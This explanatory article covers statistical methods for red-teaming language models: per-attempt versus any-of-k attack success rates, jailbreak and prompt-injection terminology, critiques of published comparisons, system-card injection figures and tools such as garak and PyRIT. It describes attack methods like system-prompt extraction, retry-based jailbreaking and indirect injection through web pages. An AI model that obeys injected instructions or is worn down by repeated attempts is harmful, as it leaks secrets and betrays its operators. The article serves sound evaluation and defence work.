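# Reproducible and automated security testing of AI systems whose outputs vary

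## Security tests and systems whose answers vary

Security testing of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, often called red teaming, means attacking it with its owner's permission to learn what a hostile user could make it do. Most systems tested today contain a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and coding assistants. The same attack, sent twice to the same language model, can succeed the first time and fail the second. Testers of ordinary software rarely face this problem, and their methods for confirming a finding rely on an attack giving the same result each time.

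### How testers confirm a conventional finding

When a researcher reports a flaw in ordinary software, the usual evidence is a proof of concept, which is a short program or a list of steps that triggers the flaw. The developer runs it, sees the crash or the leaked record, changes the code and runs it again. If nothing happens the second time, the fix works, at least against that route. A static scanner, which searches source code for known dangerous patterns, gives the same warnings whenever it applies the same rules to the same code. One run is enough in both cases because the input and the state of the machine determine what the program does. Engineers treat exceptions, such as race conditions, as awkward special cases. A race condition causes a failure only if one of two operations happens to finish first, so reproducing the failure may take thousands of tries.

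NVISO, a security consultancy, lists four assumptions behind conventional penetration testing in its blog post *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit*: a tester can define the right output for each input; behaviour is deterministic (the same input always gives the same output); the logic sits mainly in the source code; and the boundaries an attacker has to cross are explicit. A function that must return a discount of 10 on a price of 100 satisfies all four, but a model that summarises meeting notes does not, because three bullet points and two paragraphs may both be good answers, and much of what shapes them lies in the training data. The login checks, rate limits and input validation around the model are still ordinary code, and NVISO would keep testing them in the usual way.

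### Tokens, temperature and seeds

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. Temperature controls how much randomness enters the draw. As the programming site Real Python explains, the software divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax, so the probability of token *i* with logit $z_i$ at temperature $T$ is

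$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose only three tokens can follow "The sun is shining and the sky is", with invented logits of 4 for "blue", 2 for "clear" and 0 for "listening". At temperature 1, the model writes "blue" 87% of the time and "listening" less than 2%. At 0.5, "blue" rises to 98%. At 2, "blue" falls to 67% and "listening" rises to 9%. The sentence comes from NYU's guide *Effect of Temperature*, which gives "listening to old radio static" as a possible ending at temperature 2.0. A temperature of 0 would mean dividing by zero, so software usually takes the highest-scoring token every time instead, which is called greedy decoding.

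The early tokens of a reply matter most for security. A reply to a forbidden request may open with an apology or an agreement, and every later token depends on the ones before it. Sampling one unlikely token near the start can therefore turn a refusal into a full answer.

The random draws come from a generator that computes a long sequence of numbers from a starting number, the seed. The same seed gives the same sequence, and so in principle the same text, but providers do not guarantee this. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023), a guide the company has since archived, reports sending one request five times with the same seed and a temperature of 0, and getting four different texts. These texts were more alike than those in an earlier batch, which the guide attributes to the seed. But the earlier batch also ran at a temperature of 0.7,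 so the seed, the lower temperature or both could explain the similarity. Cohere, another model provider, warns that updates to a model may invalidate a seed. The remaining variation comes from the provider's hardware and serving software.

Testers can no longer count on these controls. Real Python reports that Anthropic's interface rejects any temperature other than 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6. A user's post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, describes the seed as deprecated in one OpenAI interface and missing from another.

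### One attack, ten attempts

A hypothetical online shop runs its customer-service assistant on a language model. The developer's standing instructions to the model, known as the system prompt, contain a staff discount code and a rule never to disclose it. A tester tries to extract the code by sending the same message in ten fresh conversations, with nothing else changed. The attack succeeds three times out of ten, with the assistant revealing the code on the third, seventh and ninth attempts. It refuses on the first, second, fourth, sixth and tenth. On the fifth it confirms that a staff code exists but withholds it, and on the eighth it replies about the returns policy.

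The label "vulnerable" is accurate in that the system has leaked the code. But a developer who reads it will expect a proof of concept that produces the leak on the first try. If the true success rate is 0.3, she will see a refusal seven times in ten and may close the report as unconfirmed. A tester who stopped after two attempts would have written "not vulnerable", which is the more dangerous mistake because an attacker can easily resend the message and needs only one success. The labels also make the check after a repair unreliable. If the repair changes nothing important, a developer who sends the message once still has a 70% chance of seeing a refusal and declaring the problem solved. Two testers who each try once will get contradictory results 42% of the time, even if neither makes an error.

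A usable finding includes both a success rate and the conditions under which it was measured. For example, a specific message, sent to a specific version of the assistant with specific settings, produced the code on three of ten attempts, where an attempt is one execution of one attack. Three in ten is only an estimate of the per-attempt success probability, usually written *p*, which could be well above or below 0.3. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a public security guide, recommends reporting findings with reproduction steps and observed reproduction rates instead of a single pass or fail. It adds that testers should not dismiss a high-impact outcome just because they rarely saw it.

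Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four openly available models, using four temperatures and five seeds per temperature. A judge model labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. One request for harmful instructions drew 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full ones. Across all temperatures and seeds, the label changed at least once on 18 to 28% of requests, depending on the model. With the temperature held at 1.0, the label changed across the five seeds on 13 to 24% of requests, and at temperature 0 it changed on 5 to 12%.

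The study has a single author and covers only small models (7 to 12 billion parameters). It used plain requests without crafted attack wording, and requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable. Its percentages are therefore a poor guide to how a large commercial model would respond to a skilled attacker. They still show that a single run can be misleading about whether a model refuses a request, even at the lowest temperature setting.

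### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and adversarial examples

The message to the shop's assistant is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to comply with a request its rules forbid. *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026), which presents an open-source testing framework of the same name, notes that role-play and fictional framing are familiar jailbreak techniques. Prompt injection means placing instructions in a system's input, or in material the system retrieves, to divert it from what its user or developer intends. The injection is indirect if the instructions are in a web page or document that the system reads, and the attacker is then typically someone other than the user.

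These terms overlap in use. The OWASP AI Exchange includes jailbreak attempts among the inputs for a prompt-injection test and counts the disclosure of sensitive data as a form of prompt injection, so it would classify the leaked discount code as prompt injection too. It is better to compare two test reports by what the testers sent, and through which channel, than by the labels they use.

Adversarial examples come from research on image classifiers. An attacker changes a picture so slightly that a person still sees the same object, but the classifier misclassifies it. Researchers usually cap the change at a maximum distance from the original. In one well-known demonstration, a classifier classified a stop sign as a speed-limit sign.

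The conventional assumption that repeating a test gives the same result often holds for image classifiers. A classifier's weights, the internal numbers set during training, stay fixed afterward, and many classifiers return the same label for the same image every time. An adversarial image therefore either always fools such a classifier or never does. But training is random, because it normally starts from random weights and goes through the data in random order. Two runs of the same training recipe produce different classifiers, and an image that fools one may not fool the other.

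Some defences add randomness on purpose. Randomized smoothing makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the majority vote. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) compared this defence with a version that reuses the same noise for every prediction in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. The fixed version is either always right or always wrong about a given image. The random version gives an attacker a new chance each time they resubmit the same image, and it was less robust than the fixed version against such attackers in every setting the researchers tested.

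Fixing the noise makes a test repeatable, but it can change what the test measures. Lucas and colleagues attacked DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and then cleans it with an image-generating model. Under attack, DiffPure classified 88% of images correctly when its noise was random and 67% when the noise pattern was fixed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends fixing the randomness as a diagnostic step. If an attack fails even with the randomness fixed, the attack is probably faulty. Once it works, the tester gradually restores the randomness and checks that the success rate begins to fall.

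### The five parts of an automated test

Whatever the attack, an automated test has the same five parts.

| Part | Job | In the shop example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack source | Supplies the inputs, from a fixed list or from a program that writes new ones | One message |
| Target system | The model or application under attack, with its settings, filters and tools | The assistant with its system prompt |
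| Harness | Software that sends the attacks, records the responses and computes the results | A script that opens ten fresh conversations |
| Judge | Decides whether each attempt succeeded: a rule, a model or a person | A search for the code in the reply |
| Aggregation | Turns the separate verdicts into a result | Three of ten |

In AVISE, a tool described by Lempinen and colleagues, a set of test cases supplies the attacks, a "connector" sends them to the target, an "execution engine" manages the run, "evaluators" inspect the output, and a generator writes the report. The user decides how many times to run the whole set under the same conditions, because Lempinen and colleagues consider the result of a single run often arbitrary when a system's output is random. More runs give a more accurate result but take more computing time.

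A change in any part of the target system can change the test result, even if the model stays the same. Testers can easily misjudge where that system begins and ends. The OWASP AI Exchange advises sending attacks to the application's interface, as an outside user would, so that the test includes the filters used in production. Calling the model directly tests a different system because it bypasses those filters.

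The judge also makes errors. Lempinen and colleagues built a language model judge for their jailbreak test, and it was right 92% of the time. Larsen had two models judge the replies of Llama 3.1 8B, and the share of requests whose labels changed was 32% with one judge and 27.3% with the other. In the shop example, the fifth reply confirms that a code exists but doesn't contain it, so a search for the code doesn't flag the reply. It would count as a violation under a rule against any disclosure about the hidden instructions, and the result would be four of ten.

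The same test results can lead to opposite verdicts, depending on how the tester aggregates them. If an attack succeeds in three of ten attempts, the assistant is "vulnerable" if one success is enough and "safe" if the majority decides. When a test includes many attacks, testers usually report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that the judge marks as successful. An ASR means little unless the tester also names the judge and the number of attempts per attack.

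### Repeatability, reproducibility and replicability

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that publishes much of the research in computing, has a vocabulary for confirming results. It rests on the notion of an artifact, a digital object such as a script or a dataset that the authors made for a study or that the experiment produced. According to ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging*, a result has

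- repeatability if researchers can "reliably repeat their own computation";
- reproducibility if an independent group can obtain it "using the author's own artifacts";
- replicability if an independent group can obtain it with "artifacts which they develop completely independently".

The result for the shop's assistant is repeatable if the tester sends the message ten more times and gets a similar rate. It is reproducible if the shop's own security team gets a similar rate using the tester's message, harness, judge and settings. It is replicable if another team gets a similar rate after writing its own harness and judge from a description of the test. Replication is stronger evidence because a bug in the tester's script would also affect anyone who reran it.

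Older papers may use "reproduced" and "replicated" with their meanings swapped. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) announced that it was exchanging the two definitions, and badges it issued up to 14 May 2020 originally used the older ones. Definitions also differ between organisations. In the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), for example, replicability means consistent results across studies that each collected their own data.

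None of these definitions can require the same count each time. If *p* is exactly 0.3 and nothing about the assistant changes, a second batch of ten attempts has only a 27% chance of giving three successes again, and about a 70% chance of giving two to four. ACM's fuller definitions allow for this because they refer to obtaining a measurement "with stated precision" over multiple trials. The first version of ACM's policy, *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), explicitly requires results to agree only within a tolerance acceptable for that type of experiment. For an attack that works three times in ten, the tester has to choose that tolerance, and should do so before running the second batch.

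## Deciding what result has to be reproducible

Before choosing a tolerance, a tester has to decide whether a second run should reproduce the same text, the same verdicts or only the same conclusion. A developer fixing a bug and a customer choosing between products need different kinds of agreement between runs.

### Five levels of agreement

| What recurs | In the shop example |
|---|---|
| Identical output | The assistant writes the same reply, token for token |
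| Identical verdict | The wording varies, but the judge gives every reply the same label |
| Same rate within a stated error | A second batch leaks the code about as often as the first |
| Same ranking of systems | Another tester also finds that this assistant leaks more often than a rival's |
| Same conclusion from new attacks | Another team writes its own messages and also extracts the code |

Identical output is the hardest level to reach and the least useful for security. It mainly helps testers debug a harness, where any difference between two runs could be a bug. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) restricted an open model to its highest-scoring token at every step and still got different replies to the same request. One reply had "behavior" where the other had "thoughts and behaviors", which doesn't affect whether the reply is harmful.

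Testers can reasonably require identical verdicts when an attack almost always works or almost never does. When an attack works only some of the time, they have to decide how to combine verdicts that disagree. In software testing, an oracle is whatever decides whether an output is correct. Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues (2025) distinguish an atomic oracle, which judges a single run, from an aggregated oracle, which combines the verdicts of several runs under the same conditions, in *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software*. They would let a soft requirement, such as politeness, pass if most runs meet it, but a strict one, such as a fixed data format, pass only if no run violates it.

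The shop's rule against disclosing the code is strict, so one leak in ten runs is a failure. But how strict the test is depends on the number of runs, since an assistant that leaks on one attempt in ten will still pass a ten-run test 35% of the time. Dobslaw and colleagues also examined three popular open-source testing tools, Promptfoo, DeepEval and Giskard, and found that in early 2025 none of them could combine repeated runs of the same input into one verdict.

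For a bug fix, the developer needs to know how often one attack succeeds before and after the repair. If the attack used to work every time, a single refusal is informative. If it worked three times in ten, she needs a batch of attempts. Ten refusals in a row would happen by luck only 3% of the time if the repair had done nothing. She should also try reworded versions, because a filter that blocks only the tester's exact message brings the measured rate to zero without fixing the weakness.

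The conclusion behind a release decision has to hold for attacks that have not been written yet, so a stable rate on a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence for it. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a developer whose training data comes to include the test itself. The new version then scores better on the same test, but its score cannot be compared with the old one.

When a test compares products, the ranking has to be reproducible. Two testers who use different judges may report different attack success rates and still agree on which product is weaker. However, the ranking can reverse when the number of attempts changes, even if every tester measures correctly.

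### One success in k attempts, or k in k

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, as they roughly are when each one opens a fresh conversation and nobody blocks the account. The attack fails *k* times in a row with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is therefore

$$P_{\text{any}}(k) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

and the chance that every attempt succeeds is

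$$P_{\text{all}}(k) = p^k$$

With *p* at 0.3, the shop's assistant has a 97% chance of leaking at least once in ten attempts, and about a six in a million chance of leaking in all ten.

A test usually includes many attacks, and its any-of-k rate is the average of the first formula over all of them. Two systems with the same average *p* can have very different results. In system A, every attack has a *p* of 0.1. In system B, a tenth of the attacks always work and the rest never do. Both systems score 10% with one attempt per attack. With ten attempts, A scores 65% and B still scores 10%. If all ten attempts must succeed, B still scores 10%, but A scores one in ten billion.

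The two developers also need to make different repairs, because B's has a list of specific attacks to block, while A's has a system that is slightly unreliable against every attack. Telling the two situations apart takes at least two attempts per attack. With two, A scores 19% and B scores 10%, and a log of the verdicts for each attack would show why.

If the average success probability is $\bar p$ and repeated attempts are independent, the any-of-k rate lies between $\bar p$, as in B, and $1-(1-\bar p)^k$, as in A. The rate is lower when success probabilities vary across attacks, because repeating an attack that has already worked adds nothing.

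### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues explain when it makes sense to compare two attack success rates. They begin with a medical trial in which 65% of patients survive three years on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one. Those percentages describe only the patients in the trial. To call the new treatment better, a doctor has to infer how other patients would do and accept three-year survival as a good measure of "better". Nobody would accept a comparison of two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on the other, but Chouldechova and colleagues find comparisons of this kind in well-cited jailbreak papers.

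Statisticians call the quantity a study is after the estimand, and the number computed from the data an estimate. An ASR is an estimate of a probability. To define that probability, Chouldechova and colleagues propose a "probabilistic threat model" with three components:

- success criteria, which define exactly which responses to a given request count as undesirable;
- a goal distribution, meaning the population of harmful requests that the test's requests are supposed to represent;
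- conditions, which cover the attacker's constraints, resources and information, for example whether the attacker can develop attacks on the target itself or has to carry them over from another model.

The judge is a practical substitute for the success criteria, and the list of test requests is a practical substitute for the goal distribution. The tester also has to specify how the verdicts combine. Let $q(P)$ be the chance that a single response to the request *P* meets the success criteria. A test with one attempt per request estimates the average of this chance over the goal distribution $\mathcal{D}$,

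$$\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[q(P)\right]$$

while a test that counts any success in *K* independent attempts estimates the average any-of-*K* chance,

$$\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[1-(1-q(P))^K\right]$$

Papers call both of these the attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name is misleading, because the figure is usually the share of goals an attacker reached, regardless of how many attacks each one took.

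For the shop, the tester would have to decide whether confirming that a staff code exists counts as success. The tester would also have to list the secrets and actions the shop wants to protect and describe the attacker, who might be an anonymous customer able to open ten conversations a day.

Two ASRs can be meaningfully compared if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each ASR actually measures its probability (measurement validity). A precise definition guarantees neither. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a test that counts a response as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus", which is precise but has nothing to do with safety. The two tests can follow different procedures. To compare toxic speech in English and French in Canada, testers need a common definition of toxicity but different test material for each language.

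### Published comparisons that fail

One of their examples is a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which compared two attacks on the model Llama 2 13B Chat. The paper's own method, Generation Exploitation, varies the sampling settings and leaves the request unchanged. The other, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, searches for a string of characters to add to the request. The reported ASRs were 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for Greedy Coordinate Gradient. But Generation Exploitation drew 8 responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. Greedy Coordinate Gradient drew a single response after 500 search steps. With 392 attempts, a request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison that would also give Greedy Coordinate Gradient 392 attempts,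 using the strings from its intermediate steps.

They then tested how much of the high score came from the repetition. They sent the same 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 chat models under the same 49 settings, plus two higher temperatures (1.5 and 2.0), and drew 49 responses to each request under each setting. On the 13B model, the single-attempt ASR stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, while the any-of-49 rate rose steadily as the settings allowed more randomness.

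The success probabilities of individual requests explain the difference. At low temperatures, most requests either nearly always succeed or nearly always fail, as in system B. At higher temperatures, many of the requests that nearly always succeeded do so less often, and many that nearly always failed become slightly more likely to succeed. The average success rate barely changes, but the model behaves more like system A. A request whose success probability rises from zero to 0.02 adds almost nothing to the single-attempt rate but has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 49 attempts. The smaller 7B model fit this pattern less closely, because its single-attempt rate also rose noticeably with temperature.

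A 2024 study by Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. It allowed each jailbreak about 50 attempts per request but gave the unmodified requests, its baseline, only one. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the study's 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, and 83% succeeded at least once. In the original study, the best jailbreak had scored 88% on that model, and most of the others less than 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that anyone who proposes a jailbreak and counts any success in *K* attempts should first show that it beats repeating the unmodified request.

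The 83% needs some caution because the two teams used different judges and a temperature of 2.0 is far above what most products use. Chouldechova and colleagues also show that many of the 160 requests were never harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests in the political activities category, they rate one as a clear violation of OpenAI's policy if the model complies, seven as borderline and two as no violation. Chu and colleagues had reported ASRs above 0.80 in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as evidence that jailbreaks defeat an explicit prohibition. Harmless requests will have raised the 83% too, so it probably overstates how well repetition works on requests that a model should refuse.

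Comparisons between categories have a similar weakness. If a model complies with more requests about adult content than about crime, the adult-content requests may have been milder. A judge that makes more mistakes on one system's responses than on another's can also make the systems appear to differ when they don't.

Readers often cannot detect these problems, because papers define ASR ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the published code. For example, "top-1" ASR can mean either the share of goals that at least one attack reaches or the ASR of the single best attack across all goals. If two attacks each succeed on a different half of the goals, the first definition gives 100% and the second 50%. Recalculating such figures later requires a record of every attempt, and Chouldechova and colleagues ran their own experiments because the existing logs were not detailed enough.

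The paper's experiments cover only Llama models from 2023, so the specific rates do not carry over to current systems. The argument about mismatched attempt counts is arithmetic and does not depend on the model. The paper exempts red teaming that aims only to discover whether a failure is possible, which requires one documented success rather than a rate.

### How many attempts an attacker gets

The case for counting any success is that many attackers can retry. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, argues in *When Success Rates Mislead* that failed cyberattacks often leave the target unchanged and the attacker unpunished. A 1% success rate then offers the target little protection. The case against is that some attackers cannot retry. Irregular also acknowledges that a failed attempt against a closely watched target can alert the defenders or close off the route for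 good. Such an attacker needs a very high chance of success within a few attempts. An attacker whose plan relies on the same trick at each of five steps needs it to work five times in a row. A trick that works 90% of the time gets through all five steps 59% of the time, and one that works 30% of the time almost never does.

The two sides are describing different attackers, and a large *k* can make almost any system look broken. Anthropic makes this point about its own tests in the July 2026 system card for its model Claude Opus 5, a report on the tests it ran on the model before release. In some of them, an automated attacker gets 200 attempts per scenario and can tune its attacks on the same scenarios. The company calls this "deliberately permissive", because real attackers usually don't know the details of the target and risk detection each time they retry. A developer has an obvious interest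 in that argument, but it is reasonable for closely monitored products.

Indirect prompt injection is often a third case, where the relevant figure is the success rate of a single attempt. An attacker who hides an instruction in a public web page may get only one attempt at each victim, but there can be many victims. If 100,000 agents (models that act through software tools) read the page and the instruction works 0.2% of the time, it hijacks about 200 of them.

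Where retrying is possible, the attacker's limit is usually money. Irregular proposes reporting the expected cost per success, which it calculates by dividing the total cost of all runs by the number of successes. An attack with success probability *p* takes on average $1/p$ attempts to succeed once, so if each attempt costs *c*, the expected cost is

$$\text{expected cost per success} = \frac{c}{p}$$

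If each attempt costs $1 and has a 1% chance of success, a success costs $100 on average, but about 37% of attackers would still not have succeeded after 100 attempts.

Irregular's figures measure how often a model completes a hacking challenge, but the same arithmetic applies to attacks on a model. One challenge, involving a misused encryption scheme, had a success rate of 1.7% at $3.81 per run, or $224 per success. Another required the model to move through a network and exploit a known flaw. The model succeeded more often, in 4.16% of runs, but each run cost $40.18, so a success cost $965. The cost per run has to include failed runs. Successful runs of the encryption challenge cost only $2.87 because the model stopped once it reached the goal, and using that figure would understate the cost per success by about a quarter.

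When no run succeeds, the formula can't be used, and Irregular recommends reporting how much the testers spent before they gave up. A challenge still unsolved after $10,000 of attempts is very different from one that testers abandoned after $2. Dollar figures also become outdated quickly as prices fall, so Irregular suggests publishing the number of tokens as well.

Average cost can still hide the difference between systems A and B. At $1 per attempt, both cost an attacker $10 per success overall. In A, the attacker can pick any attack and repeat it until it succeeds. In B, the wrong attack never succeeds, however much the attacker spends repeating it, but an attacker who learns which attacks work pays only $1 per success after that.

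### Prompt-injection figures in a system card

The Opus 5 card gives both single-attempt and many-attempt rates for several results, so a reader can check them against the formulas. One set comes from a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with Anthropic, other developers and the British and American government AI institutes. The benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which the testers selected because they worked on several models. Other results come from tests of coding, computer use (operating a graphical interface) and web browsing.

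Press reports supply figures for two older models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* covers an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, and VentureBeat covers computer use by Claude Opus 4.6. The table's fourth column shows what the any-of-k formula would give if every target had the same success probability. As far as the sources specify, all the Claude results are for models without additional safeguards.

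| Test | Success on one attempt | Attempts | Any-of-k if all targets were equal | Reported any-of-k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, earlier benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
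| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% (13 of 40 scenarios) |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% (1 of 14 scenarios) |
| Opus 5, browsing | 3.70% | 10 | 31% | 9% (11 of 129 scenarios) |

Every reported rate is below the equal-target figure, which suggests that weaknesses cluster in certain scenarios. The fit is rough because the automated attacker can change its attack between attempts and the published rates are rounded. For Opus 5 on the newer benchmark, a true rate between 0.15% and 0.25% would be published as 0.2%, and the formula would give 2.2% to 3.7% across that range.

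The computer-use result is almost a pure case of system B. A rate of 0.54% over 2,800 attempts means 15 successes, all in the same scenario. The attacker succeeded on about 7.5% of its attempts there and failed on all 2,600 attempts in the other thirteen scenarios, so the 0.54% average doesn't describe any of the fourteen. Anthropic's developers could learn more from studying the one scenario than from trying to lower the average.

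The two ways of counting can also rank the same systems differently. In the computer-use test, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 7.14% of attempts when it reasoned at length before acting and on 6.21% when it did not. But they succeeded in 7 of 14 scenarios with lengthy reasoning and 9 of 14 without it. With filters that inspect incoming material for injected instructions, the rate for the reasoning version fell to 5.11% of attempts, while the number of scenarios with a successful attack rose to 8. Differences of one or two scenarios out of 14 could easily be chance, so neither count supports a firm ranking.

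Anthropic also compares its model with a competitor's using different numbers of attempts. A single attempt on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, while attackers given fifteen attempts on Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time. The mismatch is harmless because it puts Opus 5 at a disadvantage, and Opus 5 still comes out ahead. Sol was 10 times as vulnerable as Opus 5 when both faced fifteen attempts and roughly 15 times as vulnerable when both faced one, so a claim that one product is "ten times safer" also needs to state the number of attempts.

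The comparison between Anthropic's own models in the coding test is less reliable. The attack success rate fell from 7.03% for Opus 4.8 to 0.56% for Opus 5, both with reasoning. But the testers had trained the attacker on an earlier set of models before using it on the latest ones. If Opus 4.8 was in the earlier set, it faced attacks developed against it, while Opus 5 faced attacks developed against other models. Chouldechova and colleagues would treat those as different conditions, and part of the improvement could come from that difference. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test.

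Most developers publish less than this. In VentureBeat's comparison of safety documents from spring 2026, only Anthropic showed how success grew with the number of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published no prompt-injection results for its Gemini 3 models. With only a single score showing that an attacker succeeds on 5% of first attempts, the any-of-10 rate could be anything from 5% to 40%.

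## Automating the attacks: tools, scale and limits

Measuring both a single-attempt rate and an any-of-*k* rate takes thousands of attempts, too many to type by hand, so testers use a harness. Four well-known open-source harnesses are garak, PyRIT, promptfoo and Inspect. They differ in where the attacks come from, how many times each attack runs and what counts as success, so two of them can produce very different rates for the same target.

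### How a garak scan works

The chip company NVIDIA maintains garak, a scanner that checks language models for weaknesses, much as network scanners check for open ports. A scan has five steps.

1. A *generator* connects garak to the target system, either a model or an application with a web interface.
2. A *probe* supplies the prompts for one kind of weakness. An optional *buff* makes altered copies of them.
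3. The probe sends each prompt several times through the generator, which collects the replies.
4. A *detector* gives each reply a score from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.5 counts as a hit, meaning a successful attack.
5. An *evaluator* reports the hits for each pairing of a probe with a detector.

According to garak's configuration guide, the tool requests five replies to each prompt by default and leaves the random seed unset. Probes that can generate any number of prompts have a soft limit of 256, so one such probe can yield 1,280 replies. garak's PyPI page lists the default as ten replies per prompt, so a test report should state the number used instead of "default settings". Five replies can also easily miss an unreliable attack. An attack that works 10% of the time fails all five times in 59% of scans, compared with 12% when each prompt gets 20 replies.

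garak's *Key Concepts and Classes* defines an attempt as an object that holds one prompt and all the replies to it, so five executions of the same attack appear in the logs as a single attempt.

The scanner's main figure pools all replies and gives the share that were hits. For attackers who can retry, garak's *Reporting* describes an any-of-*k* rate called hit@k. If a prompt produced *c* hits in *n* replies, the standard estimator is

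$$\text{hit@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible selections of *k* replies that contain no hit. For the shop's message, with three leaks in ten replies, hit@1 is 30%, hit@5 is 92% and hit@10 is 100%. The scanner averages these values over all prompts.

The value at the full number of replies is the roughest because it can only be 0% or 100% for each prompt, so the average is informative only over many prompts.

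Each garak scan saves a file with the model's settings, every prompt, every reply and the scores, plus a separate log of the hits. Someone else can use these to recompute the hit rate without querying the model again. The HTML summary is harder to reproduce because it grades the target partly by comparison with a set of recently tested models, so a grade can change when that set does. garak's *FAQ* states that the results don't have scientific validity, because scores from different probes share no common scale. A tester can compare two versions of an assistant on the same probe, but can't conclude that a 20% hit rate on one probe is worse than 10% on another.

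### PyRIT, promptfoo and Inspect

PyRIT is a Python toolkit from Microsoft for attacks that take several turns of conversation. The tester writes an objective, such as extracting the shop's staff discount code, and picks a model to act as the attacker. That model writes a message, the target replies, and a *scorer* judges the reply. If the attack has not succeeded, the attacker model writes another message based on the conversation so far. *Converters* can change a message before it reaches the target, such as by translating or encoding it.

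*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes scorers that can be a language model, a content-safety service or the tester's own code, and that can return true or false, a category or a rating. In a multi-turn attack, the score also determines whether the conversation continues, so a scoring mistake changes the attack as well as the count of successes. If the scorer marks a refusal as a success, the attack stops early and may miss a real weakness two turns later.

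A promptfoo test starts from a configuration file that lists the target, the plugins that generate attacks and the checks on the replies. Because the file is plain text, developers can store it with the product's code and run the test in the build pipeline, the automatic steps that follow every code change. But a pipeline usually needs a pass or a fail. If a build fails on any successful attack, and the suite has 100 attacks that each work 1% of the time, 63% of builds will fail with no change to the product. Two runs on identical code will give different results 46% of the time.

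OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it was buying Promptfoo, the company behind the tool. It planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for business agents, and to keep developing the open-source project. The purchase was still subject to closing conditions. By November, Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) described Promptfoo as part of OpenAI. OpenAI now owns a tool that people may use to compare its models with its competitors' models.

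Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, is a general framework for evaluating models and agents. A test in Inspect combines a dataset of inputs (the attacks, in a security test), a *solver* that produces the response and a *scorer* that grades it. The solver can be a single model call or a whole agent. Setting the number of *epochs* to 20 runs the whole dataset 20 times, and the log records the individual results.

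The licences and releases below come from Agent Security Index's November list.

| | garak | PyRIT | promptfoo | Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainer | NVIDIA | Microsoft | Promptfoo (OpenAI) | UK AI Security Institute |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | MIT | MIT | MIT |
| Latest release | 0.17.1 | 1.1.0 | 0.125.1 | 0.3.288 |
| Repeats | Five replies per prompt by default | A multi-turn attack continues until it succeeds or meets a stopping rule | No combined verdict over repeats in early 2025, according to Dobslaw and colleagues | Number of epochs |
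| Log | All prompts, replies and scores, with a separate hit log | Attack conversations | Output files | Results for each input and epoch |
| Judge | The probe's primary detector, unless the tester picks others | A scorer the tester chooses, often a model | Automated grading set in the configuration | The scorer named in the test |

### Different tools, different rates

Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, ran four open tools against the same four models in the second half of 2024. Besides garak and PyRIT they used Giskard, which tailors its attacks to a description of the application, and Meta's CyberSecEval, which concentrates on models that write code. These are the success rates that each tool's own judge gave for jailbreaks:

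| Tool | Prompts | Command R | LLaMA 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 73% | 39% | 59% | 55% |
| PyRIT, single-turn | 310 | 8% | 7% | 30% | 9% |
| Giskard | 90 | 57% | 10% | 18% | 8% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 51% | 45% | 47% | 49% |

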